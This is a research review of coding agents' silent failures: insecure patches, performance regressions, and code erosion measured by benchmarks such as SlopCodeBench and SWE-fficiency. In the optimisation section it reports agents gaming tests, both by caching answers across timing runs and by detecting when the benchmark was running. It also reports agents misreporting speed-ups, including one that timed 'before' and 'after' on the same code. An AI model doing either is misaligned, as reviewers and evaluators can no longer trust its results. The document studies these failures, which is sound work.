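Bai and colleagues gave agents tasks that were openly about security. In 85 of them, the agent had to write a safe version of a short piece of insecure code. The other 65 were real vulnerabilities to repair, and the prompt named the weakness. Seven agent programs attempted each task, and all of them used GPT-4o-mini. Bai and colleagues checked the 1,030 valid runs at four levels:

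- Level 0: the code has no syntax errors.
- Level 1: the code passes the available functional checks, including any tests.
- Level 2: Bandit reports no high-severity problem.
- Level 3: the code stays below a set risk score. The score rises when, for example, a program both takes input from users and runs shell commands, and falls when it contains recognised protections.

A patch was a possible "silent failure" if it passed levels 0 and 1 but failed level 2 or 3. There were 252 such patches, and manual review confirmed 170 as silent failures. In 39 of the confirmed cases, the agent had added a relevant but incomplete defence.

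The share of silent failures among passing runs must be higher than 170 in 1,030, because the 1,030 include runs that failed the functional checks. Reviewers also examined only the flagged patches, so they could not find vulnerabilities that both security checks missed. But Bai and colleagues chose some tasks because they expected them to reveal particular kinds of failure, so the rate does not describe security work in general.

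They divided the failures into three types:

- **Omission (82 cases, 48.2%).** The agent left out a necessary protection. In about half of these cases, it kept a dangerous function that was already in the code. For one command injection task, it added a limit on the input's length and renamed some variables, but still passed the input to the shell.
- **Introduction (52 cases, 30.6%).** The agent added a vulnerability that the original code did not have. In ten cases, it wrote a secret such as a password or signing key directly into the code.
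- **Inadequacy (36 cases, 21.2%).** The agent tried to add a protection, but an attacker could get around it. One agent compared file paths as plain text. A check that a path begins with `/srv/files`, for example, also accepts `/srv/files/../passwords`, which leads out of the folder.

Four of the agent programs divide the work among several roles, all played by the same model. A reviewer had approved most of their silent failures. In one case, the planner split a task into reading a file and formatting the answer, but left out any restriction on which files a user could request. The engineer followed the plan, and the reviewer approved the code after checking that it did everything in the plan. Bai and colleagues think that such systems pass the functional goal from role to role more reliably than the security goal, so a requirement missing from the plan is rarely added later.

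That explanation is plausible, but these cases can't show how often reviewers fail, because a run would not be among the 170 if a reviewer caught the vulnerability and the engineer fixed it. Newer models may also make better reviewers than GPT-4o-mini. The newer models tested at ETH Zurich found most of their own errors when asked directly about bugs.

### Why are the rates so much higher than for bug fixes?

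The rates differ mainly because the tasks differ. Every task in the three benchmarks gives the agent a chance to make a security mistake that a developer has already made, while most bug fixes give it no such chance. Suppose that one ordinary issue in a hundred does, and that an agent makes the mistake in three quarters of those. It would then add a vulnerability on 0.75% of issues, similar to the low rates that Sajadi and colleagues found, so the high and low rates can both be right. A company's risk depends on how much of its agents' work involves things like logins, uploaded files and shell commands.

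The tasks also require much more code. A SusVibes solution averages 175 lines, while many SWE-bench fixes change only a few. The benchmarks also test for the exact vulnerability in each task. Sajadi and colleagues had to rely on static analysers to flag suspicious code, and these would probably miss a session that never expires or a server that reads the wrong file.

Finally, the task descriptions don't state the security requirement. An agent fixing an ordinary bug can often keep whatever protection the old code had, but in these tasks it has to think of the protection itself.

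### Should a benchmark test for something nobody asked for?

When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, it counted tasks as defective if their tests checked for things the issue did not specify. By that standard, the security tests in these benchmarks look unfair, because an agent can do what the user asked and still fail on a requirement that the benchmark's builders deliberately left out of the task description.

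Zhao and colleagues left out the security risks because many users know which feature they want but not which risks come with it. A benchmark that listed the risks would not measure what those users receive. A competent developer also knows without being told that a visitor to a website should not be able to delete its files, whereas nobody could guess that pylint's test needed a function called `get_annotation`.

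This reply is convincing for the `mount` task, where the safe version has no drawbacks and no honest user would notice the difference. It is weaker for LocalAI, because somebody who runs the program on a private computer might want it to read files from any folder. The right rule depends on who can reach the server. A good developer would ask, or at least mention the choice when handing over the code. Wu and colleagues' agents had nobody to ask, and a warning would not have changed the test results.

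The effect of leaving security unmentioned varies by model. A one-sentence security reminder cut the insecure share of GPT-5.6-Sol's working solutions from 72% to 47%, but it made almost no difference for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Wu and colleagues found that even with the reminder, the models did very badly on server-side request forgery and information exposure. A general request for secure code does not specify which files or data are private, so some of these failures may still reflect a missing requirement.

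Security tests can also be too strict, accepting only the original developer's solution. Five experts reviewed the tests for 200 candidate SusVibes tasks. They judged that 6.5% of the tests were tied to the developer's code and that another 44.0% might reject some unusual but secure solutions. They revised the tests where they could, and 186 tasks remained. Still, Wu and colleagues point to a public SusVibes test for Django that checks whether the code calls a particular protective function. Their own tests carry out real attacks, which any secure solution should withstand. Most working solutions failed those tests too, so overly strict tests are unlikely to be the main reason for the high rates of insecure code.

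## Do passing patches make programs slower?

Researchers have measured performance less than security or maintainability. A security test can check whether an attack works, but a slowdown is a matter of degree and may appear only with far more data than a test uses. The main direct comparison for ordinary bug fixes found that agents' passing patches run about as fast as human fixes on average, although a few take more than twice as long. Researchers don't yet know how often such patches slow programs down under realistic loads.

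### Why a slowdown passes the tests

On the contributors page, the agent replaced a set with a list, so the work now grows with the square of the number of addresses. Suppose that comparing two addresses takes 20 nanoseconds and looking one up in a set takes 50:

| Different addresses | Comparisons in the list | Time with the list | Time with the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.1 ms | 0.005 ms |
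| 10,000 | about 50 million | 1 s | 0.5 ms |
| 100,000 | about 5 billion | 100 s | 5 ms |

At 100 addresses, the patch adds a tenth of a millisecond, much less than the time it takes to start git. At 100,000, the loop takes up nearly all the running time, and most visitors will have left before the page loads. Developers keep test inputs small so that thousands of tests can finish in minutes, so test suites normally cover only cases like the first.

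When tests set a time limit, it is often too generous to catch a slowdown. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that GitHub's Copilot agent added to the build tool rsbuild along with a speed-up. The test requires a function to process 100 file paths within 100 milliseconds. Even the old version takes only about 0.04 milliseconds, so the function could become 2,000 times slower than that and still pass.

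Tests with tight time limits fail at random on a busy machine. Earlier research reviewed by Qi and colleagues found that repeated runs of small benchmarks on cloud computers vary by between 0.03% and more than 100%. Even the order in which a compiler links a program's files can make a speed-up look like a slowdown.

Ordinary unit tests are a poor measure of speed, as the benchmark *SWE-Perf* (2025) shows. Its 140 tasks come from pull requests that made Python projects faster, and it measures the gain by timing the projects' own unit tests. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) timed the human patches again in three rounds on four types of cloud machine. The median change in running time was −0.03%, and only 48 of the 140 patches were faster than the old code every time. On GSO and SWE-fficiency, two benchmarks with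 workloads designed to test speed, the median reductions in running time were 54% and 56%.

Those benchmarks use different pull requests, which may contain bigger improvements. SWE-Perf also counts only the part of a speed-up that is statistically supported across repeated runs, so the true median speed-up is probably somewhat larger. Still, if deliberate speed-ups barely change how long unit tests take, accidental slowdowns of the same size would be just as hard to detect.

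### Ordinary bug fixes timed against human ones

*Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (Peng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) timed passing patches for issues that were mostly unrelated to speed. The issues came from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench-Live, a similar benchmark with more recent issues. Claude Opus 5, GPT 5.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max attempted them using a small version of SWE-agent.

The researchers timed the fail-to-pass test, because it runs the code that the patch changes. A single run is too short to measure, so they repeated the test enough times, typically about 16,000, for the fastest patch to take four to eight seconds. They did this five times for each patch on reserved processor cores. They also counted the instructions the processor executed, a measure that other programs on the machine hardly affect. After they dropped unsuitable tests and issues with only one distinct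 solution, 262 issues remained.

Of the models' 974 passing patches for these issues, 290 were effectively identical to the human fix, 357 needed fewer instructions and 327 needed more. GPT 5.6's patches averaged 99.0% of the human fix's instruction count, and Qwen's, the slowest, averaged 100.5%. For 42% of the issues, some solutions differed by more than chance would explain, but the differences were usually tiny. The median spread between solutions to the same issue was 0.2%.

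Peng and colleagues also report that the models' ranking by speed is nearly the reverse of their ranking by issues solved. They conclude that the two abilities are independent, but four models are too few to establish that. On the 211 issues that all four solved, a single patch that doubles the instruction count raises a model's average by about a third of a percentage point, and the averages of GPT 5.6 and Claude Opus 5 differ by only 0.4 points.

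The few large differences matter more. One comes from the astronomy library Astropy, which has a function that checks whether an installed package is recent enough. The developers had recently stopped using a component called `pkg_resources` for this check, which cut Astropy's import time from 0.28 to 0.16 seconds. In the process they removed a line that cleaned up version numbers, which made the function crash on versions such as "0.12dev".

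All of these patches passed their tests. The human fix and DeepSeek's patch restored the missing line, and the timed runs took 3.97 seconds. GPT 5.6 and Qwen went back to `pkg_resources`, which took 9.15 seconds. This undid a deliberate improvement and made the function slower even for version numbers that had never caused a crash. Claude's patch used `pkg_resources` only when the lighter method failed, so it slowed down only the cases that used to crash, and the runs took 5.49 seconds. A program probably checks versions too rarely for its users to notice, but the same mistake in a function that runs constantly would slow the program much more.

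This method can't detect the problem on the contributors page. Repeating a test thousands of times magnifies the time each call takes, but the input stays small. With three addresses and the timings assumed above, the list would be faster than the set. Peng and colleagues also excluded 206 issues whose tests read files, use a network or do other input and output, which makes timings erratic. They would have excluded the contributors test because it runs git. This rule would also exclude many tests that could reveal a common cause of slow software, code that sends a database hundreds of queries when one would do.

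The comparison also gives little evidence about whether a patch made the old code slower, because the timed test fails on the old code and so can't provide a normal running time from before the patch. The small CPU and memory differences that Sun and colleagues found on SWE-bench Lite don't help either, because they are differences between models. Human developers often slow their programs down. In a 2017 study that Qi and colleagues cite, Chen and Shang found significant performance regressions in 19.6% of the commits they examined in the data-processing system Hadoop and 67.4% of those in the library RxJava. Nobody seems to have produced a comparable figure for agents' bug fixes.

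### When agents set out to make code faster

There is much more evidence about agents that try to speed code up. A failed attempt usually just wastes a reviewer's time, which is less harmful than slowing code down while fixing something else, but it can also make the program slower.

To study such attempts in real projects, Qi and colleagues started with 71,677 pull requests that six agents had opened by October 2025 in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. A text filter reduced these to 7,660, and language models reduced them further to 1,613. The researchers read those and kept the 1,262 that mainly aimed to remove an inefficiency. Copilot wrote 488 of these fixes and OpenAI's Codex wrote 438. The most common remedy was caching, or storing a result to avoid computing it again.

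Projects merged 57% of the fixes on which they reached a decision. Only 11% of all fixes came with a performance test or benchmark, and about a third of those tests used a toy workload. Projects accepted 51% of the fixes with a performance test and 58% of those with no test changes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewers asked for a measurement in 3% of the rejected pull requests.

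Human performance fixes often lack this evidence too. Agents changed some kind of test in 37% of their fixes, compared with 15% for humans in an earlier study of different projects.

The share of earlier agent pull requests that a project had merged predicted whether it would accept these fixes much better than anything about the tests did. Projects that had merged at most 40% accepted 33% of the fixes, while those that had merged more than 90% accepted 84%. With Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, the person who ran the agent usually merged the result too, often within minutes. The owner of the audio player wavesurfer.js merged one Codex fix after four minutes. The fix was meant to store a spectrogram's data so that zooming would not recompute it, but the code checks a field that it never sets, so zooming can still recompute the data every time.

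*How Do Agentic AI Systems Address Performance Optimizations?* (Opu, Asaduzzaman and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to find 1,221 performance-related pull requests in an earlier version of the same collection. Projects rejected 36.5% of them, compared with 22.7% of agents' other pull requests. Projects rejected 43% of the fixes that Qi and colleagues selected by hand.

These rejections are weak evidence that the code was slow. In the hand-selected set, 61% of the rejections came without a reason, and only 6% came with doubts about the benefit. Opu and colleagues also found that projects rejected changes to user interfaces more often than low-level changes such as compiler improvements. But Codex wrote more than 90% of the low-level changes, and its users tend to merge their own agent's work, which may explain the difference.

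### What happened when researchers ran the fixes again

Qi and colleagues tested whether fixes delivered the promised gains, using one sample of rejected fixes and another of merged ones.

For the first sample, they drew 30 rejected fixes whose descriptions reported a measurement, and got 23 to run. A Claude Opus agent timed the code three times before and three times after each fix. A claim counted as reproduced if the fix achieved at least half the reported gain, or a speed-up of at least 1.2 times if the description gave no number. Six claims were reproduced, four were partly reproduced and 13 were not. Of those 13, six fixes made the program slower, five had no measurable effect, one crashed, and one did not contain the change it described.

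Some of the slowdowns were severe. A change to the query engine Opteryx made a 1,000-row query 80 times slower. A cache in an add-on for the 3D program Blender made one benchmark 57 times slower. The agent that wrote the cache had taken both its "before" and "after" measurements on the same version of the code. However, the timing agent had to invent the workload for 16 of the 23 fixes, so some fixes may work better on the inputs their authors had in mind.

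The second sample contained 30 merged fixes that had changed a test. The researchers ran each version 12 times at three input sizes, alternating between the old and new code so that changes in the machine's speed would affect both. To meet their standard, a fix had to show a significant gain of at least 5% at the largest size and match any specific gain claimed for it. Eighteen fixes did so, and three gained less than claimed. Another six had no gain of at least 5%, and three were slower than the old code.

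The tests included with the merged fixes would rarely have caught a fix that failed to improve performance. The tests could run on the old code in 28 cases, and in 17 of those they passed even without the improvement. Only two of the 30 fixes had tests that failed on the old code for a performance reason.

The result also depended on the input size. In the Java library java-util, an agent replaced a step-by-step search through a map's keys with a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range left to search. The new code was 9% slower with the four keys in the pull request's test, but 4.8 times as fast with 600 keys. It also failed to find a key if the keys had been added in descending order, a bug the project later fixed. Fourteen of the 30 merged fixes changed the program's behaviour in a way their descriptions did not mention.

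The researchers chose and measured the two samples differently, so comparing them can't show whether maintainers recognise good fixes. They also picked merged fixes that were easy to run in isolation, which favours small changes with small gains. The failure rates therefore don't apply to all performance fixes by agents, but they do show that neither a merge nor a benchmark figure in a patch's description is good evidence that a program got faster.

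### Measuring speed reliably

Optimisation benchmarks ask an agent to speed up a piece of code and compare the result with an expert's improvement. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) has 102 tasks based on human optimisations in ten projects. The agent receives the project and a slow script. Its patch must pass correctness checks and achieve at least 95% of the human speed-up across a set of performance tests.

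They average the speed-ups on the different tests with the harmonic mean, which gives most weight to the worst results. If a patch makes one test ten times slower and another 1,000 times faster, the more usual geometric mean is 10, a tenfold speed-up, while the harmonic mean is about 0.2, a slowdown.

*SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) measures speed and correctness separately on 498 tasks from nine Python libraries. The projects' own tests check that the code still works, and a script written by hand for each task measures the speed. Each run has its own processor cores and memory. When a language model wrote the scripts instead, 47% of them showed no significant speedup from the expert's patch. Writing a realistic speed test therefore takes skill, which is one reason few bug fixes come with one.

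Some of the agents that Ma and colleagues tested also cheated on the timing tests, by saving answers from one run for the next or by checking whether the benchmark was running the code. The benchmark now rejects both tricks, and the GSO leaderboard publishes a second score that penalises similar ones. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) generates new inputs from secret random seeds for each timing, so stored answers are useless.

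### How well do agents optimise?

Agents have improved quickly on GSO. In May 2025, the best model reached the human standard on fewer than 5% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 was the first to reach 25%, according to the GSO team's winter 2025 update, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO* page lists 44% for the later Claude Opus 4.7. On the 32 tasks in *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which are based on scientific programs, 16 agents each wrote correct code for 26 to 32 tasks but made 8 to 23 at least twice as fast.

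SWE-fficiency seems to show much less progress, because its best published score is only 0.225, where 1 means matching the experts. The breakdown by task looks very different:

| Model | Failed the tests | Slower than the original | Faster, but not than the expert | Faster than the expert | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9% | 1% | 47% | 43% | 0.225 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11% | 3% | 34% | 52% | 0.148 |
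| DeepSeek V3.1 | 19% | 18% | 44% | 18% | 0.043 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 18% | 34% | 8% | 0.031 |

The overall score is a harmonic mean, so a few bad results can lower it sharply. GPT-5.2 scored 0.148 even though it beat the expert on more than half of the tasks. If an agent matches the expert on nine tasks but fails to speed up the code on a tenth, where the expert made it 100 times faster, its score is 0.09. Chen and colleagues calculated that the worst ten of the 498 tasks carry between 58% and 83% of the weight in an agent's score. They also found that, on 85% of the GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks that gave consistent results across machines, at least one of ten public submissions matched or beat the human patch.

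The "slower than the original" column is the closest these benchmarks come to measuring damage. Among patches that passed the tests, about 1% from Claude Opus 4.5, 22% from DeepSeek V3.1 and 30% from Gemini 2.5 Pro made the program slower. Some of these patches may have had no real effect on speed and come out slightly slower by chance. The agents also had a slow workload they could time before submitting. An agent fixing an ordinary bug usually has no such workload to reveal a slowdown, but it also has less reason to rewrite code that already runs fast.

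## Does code become harder to change as agents keep building on it?

When agents keep extending their own programs, the code usually becomes more tangled and repetitive. There is much less evidence that this makes the next change harder. In experiments so far, agents have succeeded about as often on messy code as on clean code, as long as the code worked.

A single patch can't show how much extra work it will cause, because that work falls on whoever makes the next change, as with the duplicate `tidy` function on the contributors page. The maintainers who rejected patches for code quality in METR's study were predicting this extra work, not measuring it. SWE-bench can't measure it either, because it starts every task from the human developers' code and discards the agent's patch after grading it.

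### Making agents live with their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages called checkpoints, 196 in total. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it receives an extended specification and the code it left behind, but no record of its earlier conversation. The agent never sees the tests. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent has to choose the internal structure.

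In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching source code. At the first checkpoint, the tool only has to search Python files for fixed text and simple patterns. The second checkpoint adds support for JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches that follow the grammar of the code, the fourth adds automatic corrections, and the fifth adds support for three more languages. An agent that writes Python-specific logic throughout its first version will have to rewrite much of it at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth.

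Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decline. The first, erosion, is the concentration of a program's complexity in a few overgrown functions. They give each function a mass that depends on its cyclomatic complexity and its length:

- mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)
- erosion = total mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ total mass of all functions

Suppose that a program has three functions. The table shows its erosion at the start and after three different changes:

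| Program | Functions (complexity, lines) | Masses | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (4, 16), (6, 25), (14, 64) | 16, 30, 112 | 112/158 = 0.71 |
| Third function grows | (4, 16), (6, 25), (20, 100) | 16, 30, 200 | 200/246 = 0.81 |
| New function added | (4, 16), (6, 25), (14, 64), (6, 36) | 16, 30, 112, 36 | 112/194 = 0.58 |
| Third function split in two | (4, 16), (6, 25), (7, 32), (8, 32) | 16, 30, 40, 45 | 0/131 = 0 |

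Erosion rises when an agent adds a new feature to the biggest function and falls when it writes a separate function instead, even though the old function is no simpler. Splitting the big function can reduce erosion to zero while the program still makes exactly the same decisions. A split can make the code much easier to understand if each part has a clear purpose, but erosion falls by the same amount if the cut is arbitrary.

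The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are redundant or duplicated. A tool finds duplicated blocks and checks the code against 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as variables used only once. If 30 lines of a 100-line program match a pattern and 20 are duplicated, with 10 lines in both groups, verbosity is 0.40 because each line counts only once.

### How the programs changed

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models and found that erosion rose between the first and last checkpoints in 77% of runs, and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7.

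Claude Opus 4.7's solution to a problem called forge shows how this happens. At first, its `main` function had 38 lines and a complexity of 13, and it used Python's standard library to read the options a user types. By the eighth and last checkpoint, the function had 240 lines and a complexity of 92, and its mass had risen from about 80 to about 1,425. The agent had replaced the library call with its own loop, which handled each of seven options in two nearly identical branches.

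Almost all the growth in verbosity came from duplication. The measure of duplicated structure rose by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns rose by only 0.3%.

No model solved any problem from beginning to end. GPT 5.5 did best, passing all the tests at 14.8% of the checkpoints. Each checkpoint includes the tests from earlier ones, so one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled over the course of a problem. These results don't show that the agents' code caused the failures or the rising cost, because the programs also had to do more at each checkpoint. A fair test would also have agents start the later checkpoints from well-written code.

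### Agents' programs and human ones

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects, from hobby programs to major frameworks. They sampled up to 30 commits from each project's history.

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Mean erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Mean verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
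| Change in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Change in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |

The agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the human code. Verbosity rose nearly as often in the human projects as in the agents' programs, but by much less each time.

It is hard to compare how quickly agents' code and human projects decline, because the steps differ. An agent's step is a checkpoint that adds a major feature to a small, young program, while a human project's step is the interval between two sampled commits. Even a lot of work in that interval barely changes the average of a large, old codebase. The patterns used to measure wasteful writing may also favour humans, because Orlanski and colleagues chose them partly to catch habits they had seen in agents' code. The erosion measure doesn't have this problem. The study didn't have human developers work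 through the same 36 problems, which would have been the best comparison.

High scores don't always indicate neglect. The machine-learning library transformers has a verbosity of 0.45, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models. Scikit-learn, whose maintainers judged agents' patches for METR, has an erosion of 0.41, above the human average.

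### Asking for cleaner code

Orlanski and colleagues also tried two prompts that asked for better code. The "anti-slop" prompt told the agent to avoid overgrown functions, heavy nesting, needless checks and similar faults. The "plan-first" prompt told it to plan before coding and to tidy up afterwards. These are the results for GPT 5.5:

| Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints passed | Cost per checkpoint |
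|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only solve the task | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% | $1.51 |
| Anti-slop | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% | $1.68 |
| Plan-first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2% | $1.61 |

Both prompts made the code much cleaner from the start, but it usually still got worse at about the same rate. The one exception was GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt, whose code improved between the first and last checkpoints.

GPT 5.5 passed 29 checkpoints without the anti-slop prompt and 18 with it. The drop may be partly chance, because failures carry forward to later checkpoints, so mistakes in a few problems could account for it. GPT 5.3 Codex passed the same number with and without the prompt.

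In October 2026, the newest model on the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page was still GPT 5.5. The page lists its verbosity as 0.27, compared with 0.32 in the paper, but its erosion is the same in both. The page describes a larger set of patterns than the paper does, so verbosity scores can be compared only within the same version of the benchmark.

Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026), in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, ran four newer models on 35 of the problems, though none of them was its company's leading model. Some agents worked undisturbed. Others received a general reminder about readable code each time they changed a file. A third group received the reminder along with a list of the functions they had just changed whose complexity was above 6. These are the approximate erosion scores of the finished programs:

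| Model | No message | Reminder | Reminder and list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.43 | 0.05 | below 0.01 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.63 | 0.43 | below 0.01 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.71 | 0.53 | below 0.01 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.83 | 0.70 | below 0.01 |

Without a message, these models' programs were about as eroded as the older models'. With the list, erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint. Steady measurement therefore stopped a decline that a prompt at the start of each checkpoint had only delayed.

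Much of this improvement came from splitting functions, as in the last row of the worked example. Chapados and colleagues recalculated erosion as if every function with only one caller were still part of that caller. Only 8 to 18% of the difference between programs written with and without the list then remained for DeepSeek, GLM and Luna. But the code also became simpler for these models, with 14 to 21% fewer branches in total, which splitting can't explain. The splits were often sensible too. In a manual review of the 20 largest reductions in DeepSeek's and GLM's runs, 17 had divided the code into clearly named parts that a developer could test separately.

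### Tidy lines and complicated files

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on real projects instead of new programs. It uses 100 pairs of versions from 68 Python projects, and the two versions in a pair are on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. Starting from the older version, an agent has up to 20 rounds to make the code pass the newer version's tests. In each round, one copy of the model studies the failing tests and writes at most five requirements, and another copy changes the code to meet them.

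Chen and colleagues compared the agents' final code with the human developers' newer version for the problems the agents solved. They used Pylint, which checks conventions such as naming and line length, and the Maintainability Index, which combines several older measures into one score. On Pylint, 15 of the 20 models scored better than the human code more often than they scored worse, but on the Maintainability Index, all 20 scored worse more often than better.

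Chen and colleagues conclude that models have learned the visible rules of good style but not the deeper structure that makes code easy to maintain. The Maintainability Index is a weak basis for the second half of that conclusion. Paul Oman and Jack Hagemeister proposed the index in 1992, and a common form of it is:

171 − 5.2 ln *V* − 0.23 *C* − 16.2 ln *L*

Here *C* is the average cyclomatic complexity, *L* is the average number of lines, and *V* is the Halstead volume, a measure of size based on the operators and operands in the code. Doubling *L* alone lowers the score by about 11 points, as much as raising *C* by 49. The index therefore depends largely on size, and a developer can raise it by splitting a long file in two. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison in which Code Health did better than the Maintainability Index on a maintainability benchmark.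 Borg, however, works for CodeScene, which sells the Code Health tool.

The agents in SWE-CI also changed fewer lines than the humans had. Chen and colleagues suggest that the humans' extra lines were investments in better structure. That may be true, but the agents had instructions to make only necessary changes and not to expand the scope of their work. The human developers had no such instructions, and over 233 days they could also reorganise code for reasons unrelated to the tests. The comparison shows that agents leave such reorganisation undone under these instructions, but not that they can't do it.

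The agents often broke working code. Most models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking a previously passing test, and only two models, both Claude Opus, did so on more than half. These rates are probably worse than in normal use because the benchmark forbade the agents to run any tests.

### Does erosion predict trouble?

An early announcement of SlopCodeBench, *slop code bench*, reported that progress was "constrained when structural erosion accumulates". The later paper contains figures that contradict this. Orlanski and colleagues calculated how well measurements at one checkpoint predicted the pass rate and cost of the next, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one:

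| Measurement | Next pass rate | Next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |
| Duplicated share of the code | −0.042 | 0.114 |
| Highest complexity of any function | −0.117 | 0.356 |
| Number of lines | −0.212 | 0.502 |

Erosion was almost unrelated to whether the agent passed the next tests and only weakly related to cost. The number of lines of code predicted both much better. Orlanski and colleagues tried nine versions of erosion with different thresholds and weights, and none predicted cost nearly as well as the line count did.

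These figures don't show what causes what. Later checkpoints have longer programs and usually harder specifications, which could explain why length predicts cost. The figures could also hide a real effect of erosion if the more capable models write more tangled code but still pass more tests.

The experiment by Chapados and colleagues is better evidence because it changed erosion deliberately. The list of complex functions removed nearly all the erosion that remained with the reminder, yet the share of hidden tests passed at the final checkpoint rose by only 0.3 percentage points on average. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.2 to +1.8, so a large benefit is unlikely on programs of this size. Simpler code may have helped a little while the extra rewriting introduced new mistakes that cancelled out the gain. Chapados and colleagues expect a benefit in much larger programs after many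 more changes, but no benchmark they used is long enough to test that.

Structural measures also sometimes disagree. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) compared how well two software architectures held up as agents repeatedly changed them, and SlopCodeBench's erosion measure gave the opposite result to the main comparison.

### The same task on clean and messy code

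Another way to test how messy code affects agents is to give an agent the same task in a clean and a messy version of the same project. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) made six such pairs for *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*. For three pairs, agents made a clean private codebase messier by duplicating logic, merging functions and adding dead code. For the other three, agents cleaned up a public project. Both versions in a pair behaved the same, but the messy one had many more SonarQube warnings.

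Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 33 tasks ten times each on a cleaner and a messier version of the code, for a total of 660 runs. It passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code. On the cleaner code, it read 7.1% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited.

The pass rates were so high that cleaner code could hardly have raised them. Trivedi and Schmitt also tried a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, but left it out because it failed too often for them to compare its token use. A weak model might depend more on clean code, so the result may apply only to agents that can do the tasks easily.

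The saving in tokens is also uncertain. In the 27 tasks that remain after excluding six simple controls, the agent used fewer tokens on the cleaner code in 16 and more in 11. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven more than 40% of the time. The savings came mainly from tasks that involved several parts of a program. In one project, where the messy version was more than six times as complex per thousand lines, the agent used 29% fewer tokens on the cleaner version. In three other projects, where the versions differed less in complexity, it used slightly more tokens on the cleaner one. Very tangled code may therefore increase agents' token use, while ordinary mess may make little difference. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which makes SonarQube, so they had an interest in finding a larger effect than they did.

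Two of the tasks show why the results vary. In the bytecode library BCEL, the cleanup had replaced two enormous functions with short ones that called named helpers. The agent could search for the right helper by name and used 35% fewer tokens. In the job-management system Genie, the cleanup had added helpers around a complicated function but left its main logic alone. The agent then had more places to look and used 8% more tokens.

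### Broken code costs more than ugly code

Neither version of the code in those pairs came from an agent doing ordinary maintenance. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested that case in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, using 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent attempted the second and third changes twice each, with the same task and tests, starting once from the developers' code and once from the code it had produced in the earlier steps. Five agent programs, each run with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

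The agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code. The gap was wider when success also required that all the tests from earlier steps still passed:

| State of the agent's own starting code | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Already failed earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
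| Passed all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

In about two thirds of the cases, the agents inherited code that was already broken. They almost never repaired it, but they hadn't been asked to and couldn't see the failing tests. The broken code also lowered their success rate on the new task itself by 7.6 points.

The last row matters most for hidden regressions, because it covers code that had passed its tests. On these tasks, the agents did as well on their own code as on the developers'. After excluding a few cases, such as tasks that the earlier changes had already solved, Pan and colleagues estimated a 2.7-point difference in favour of the agents' code (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1). They conclude that any disadvantage from building on agents' code is at most half a point.

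That conclusion is too strong. If success means only solving the new task, the difference is −1.1 points with an interval from −3.8 to +1.6, which is consistent with a disadvantage of nearly four points. Chance alone can produce differences of this size: at the first step, where both attempts started from identical code, the runs that went on to use the agent's own code did 1.8 points better.

Bad structure also had little time to build up in this setting. The median project had only 1,744 lines of Python and the median human patch changed 17 lines, so even the third task usually started from a program in which the agent had changed only a few dozen lines. Pan and colleagues looked for properties of the earlier patches, including size and complexity, that made the next task more likely to fail, and found none. But in only 36 cases did an agent fail when building on its own working code and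 succeed when building on the developers' code, which is too few to detect a modest effect.

### When people take over the code

An agent can read a 240-line function in seconds, so results for agents may not apply to people. The best experiment with human developers, by Borg and colleagues, had 151 participants, 95% of them professionals. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, new participants each received one of these solutions at random and had to extend it without AI.

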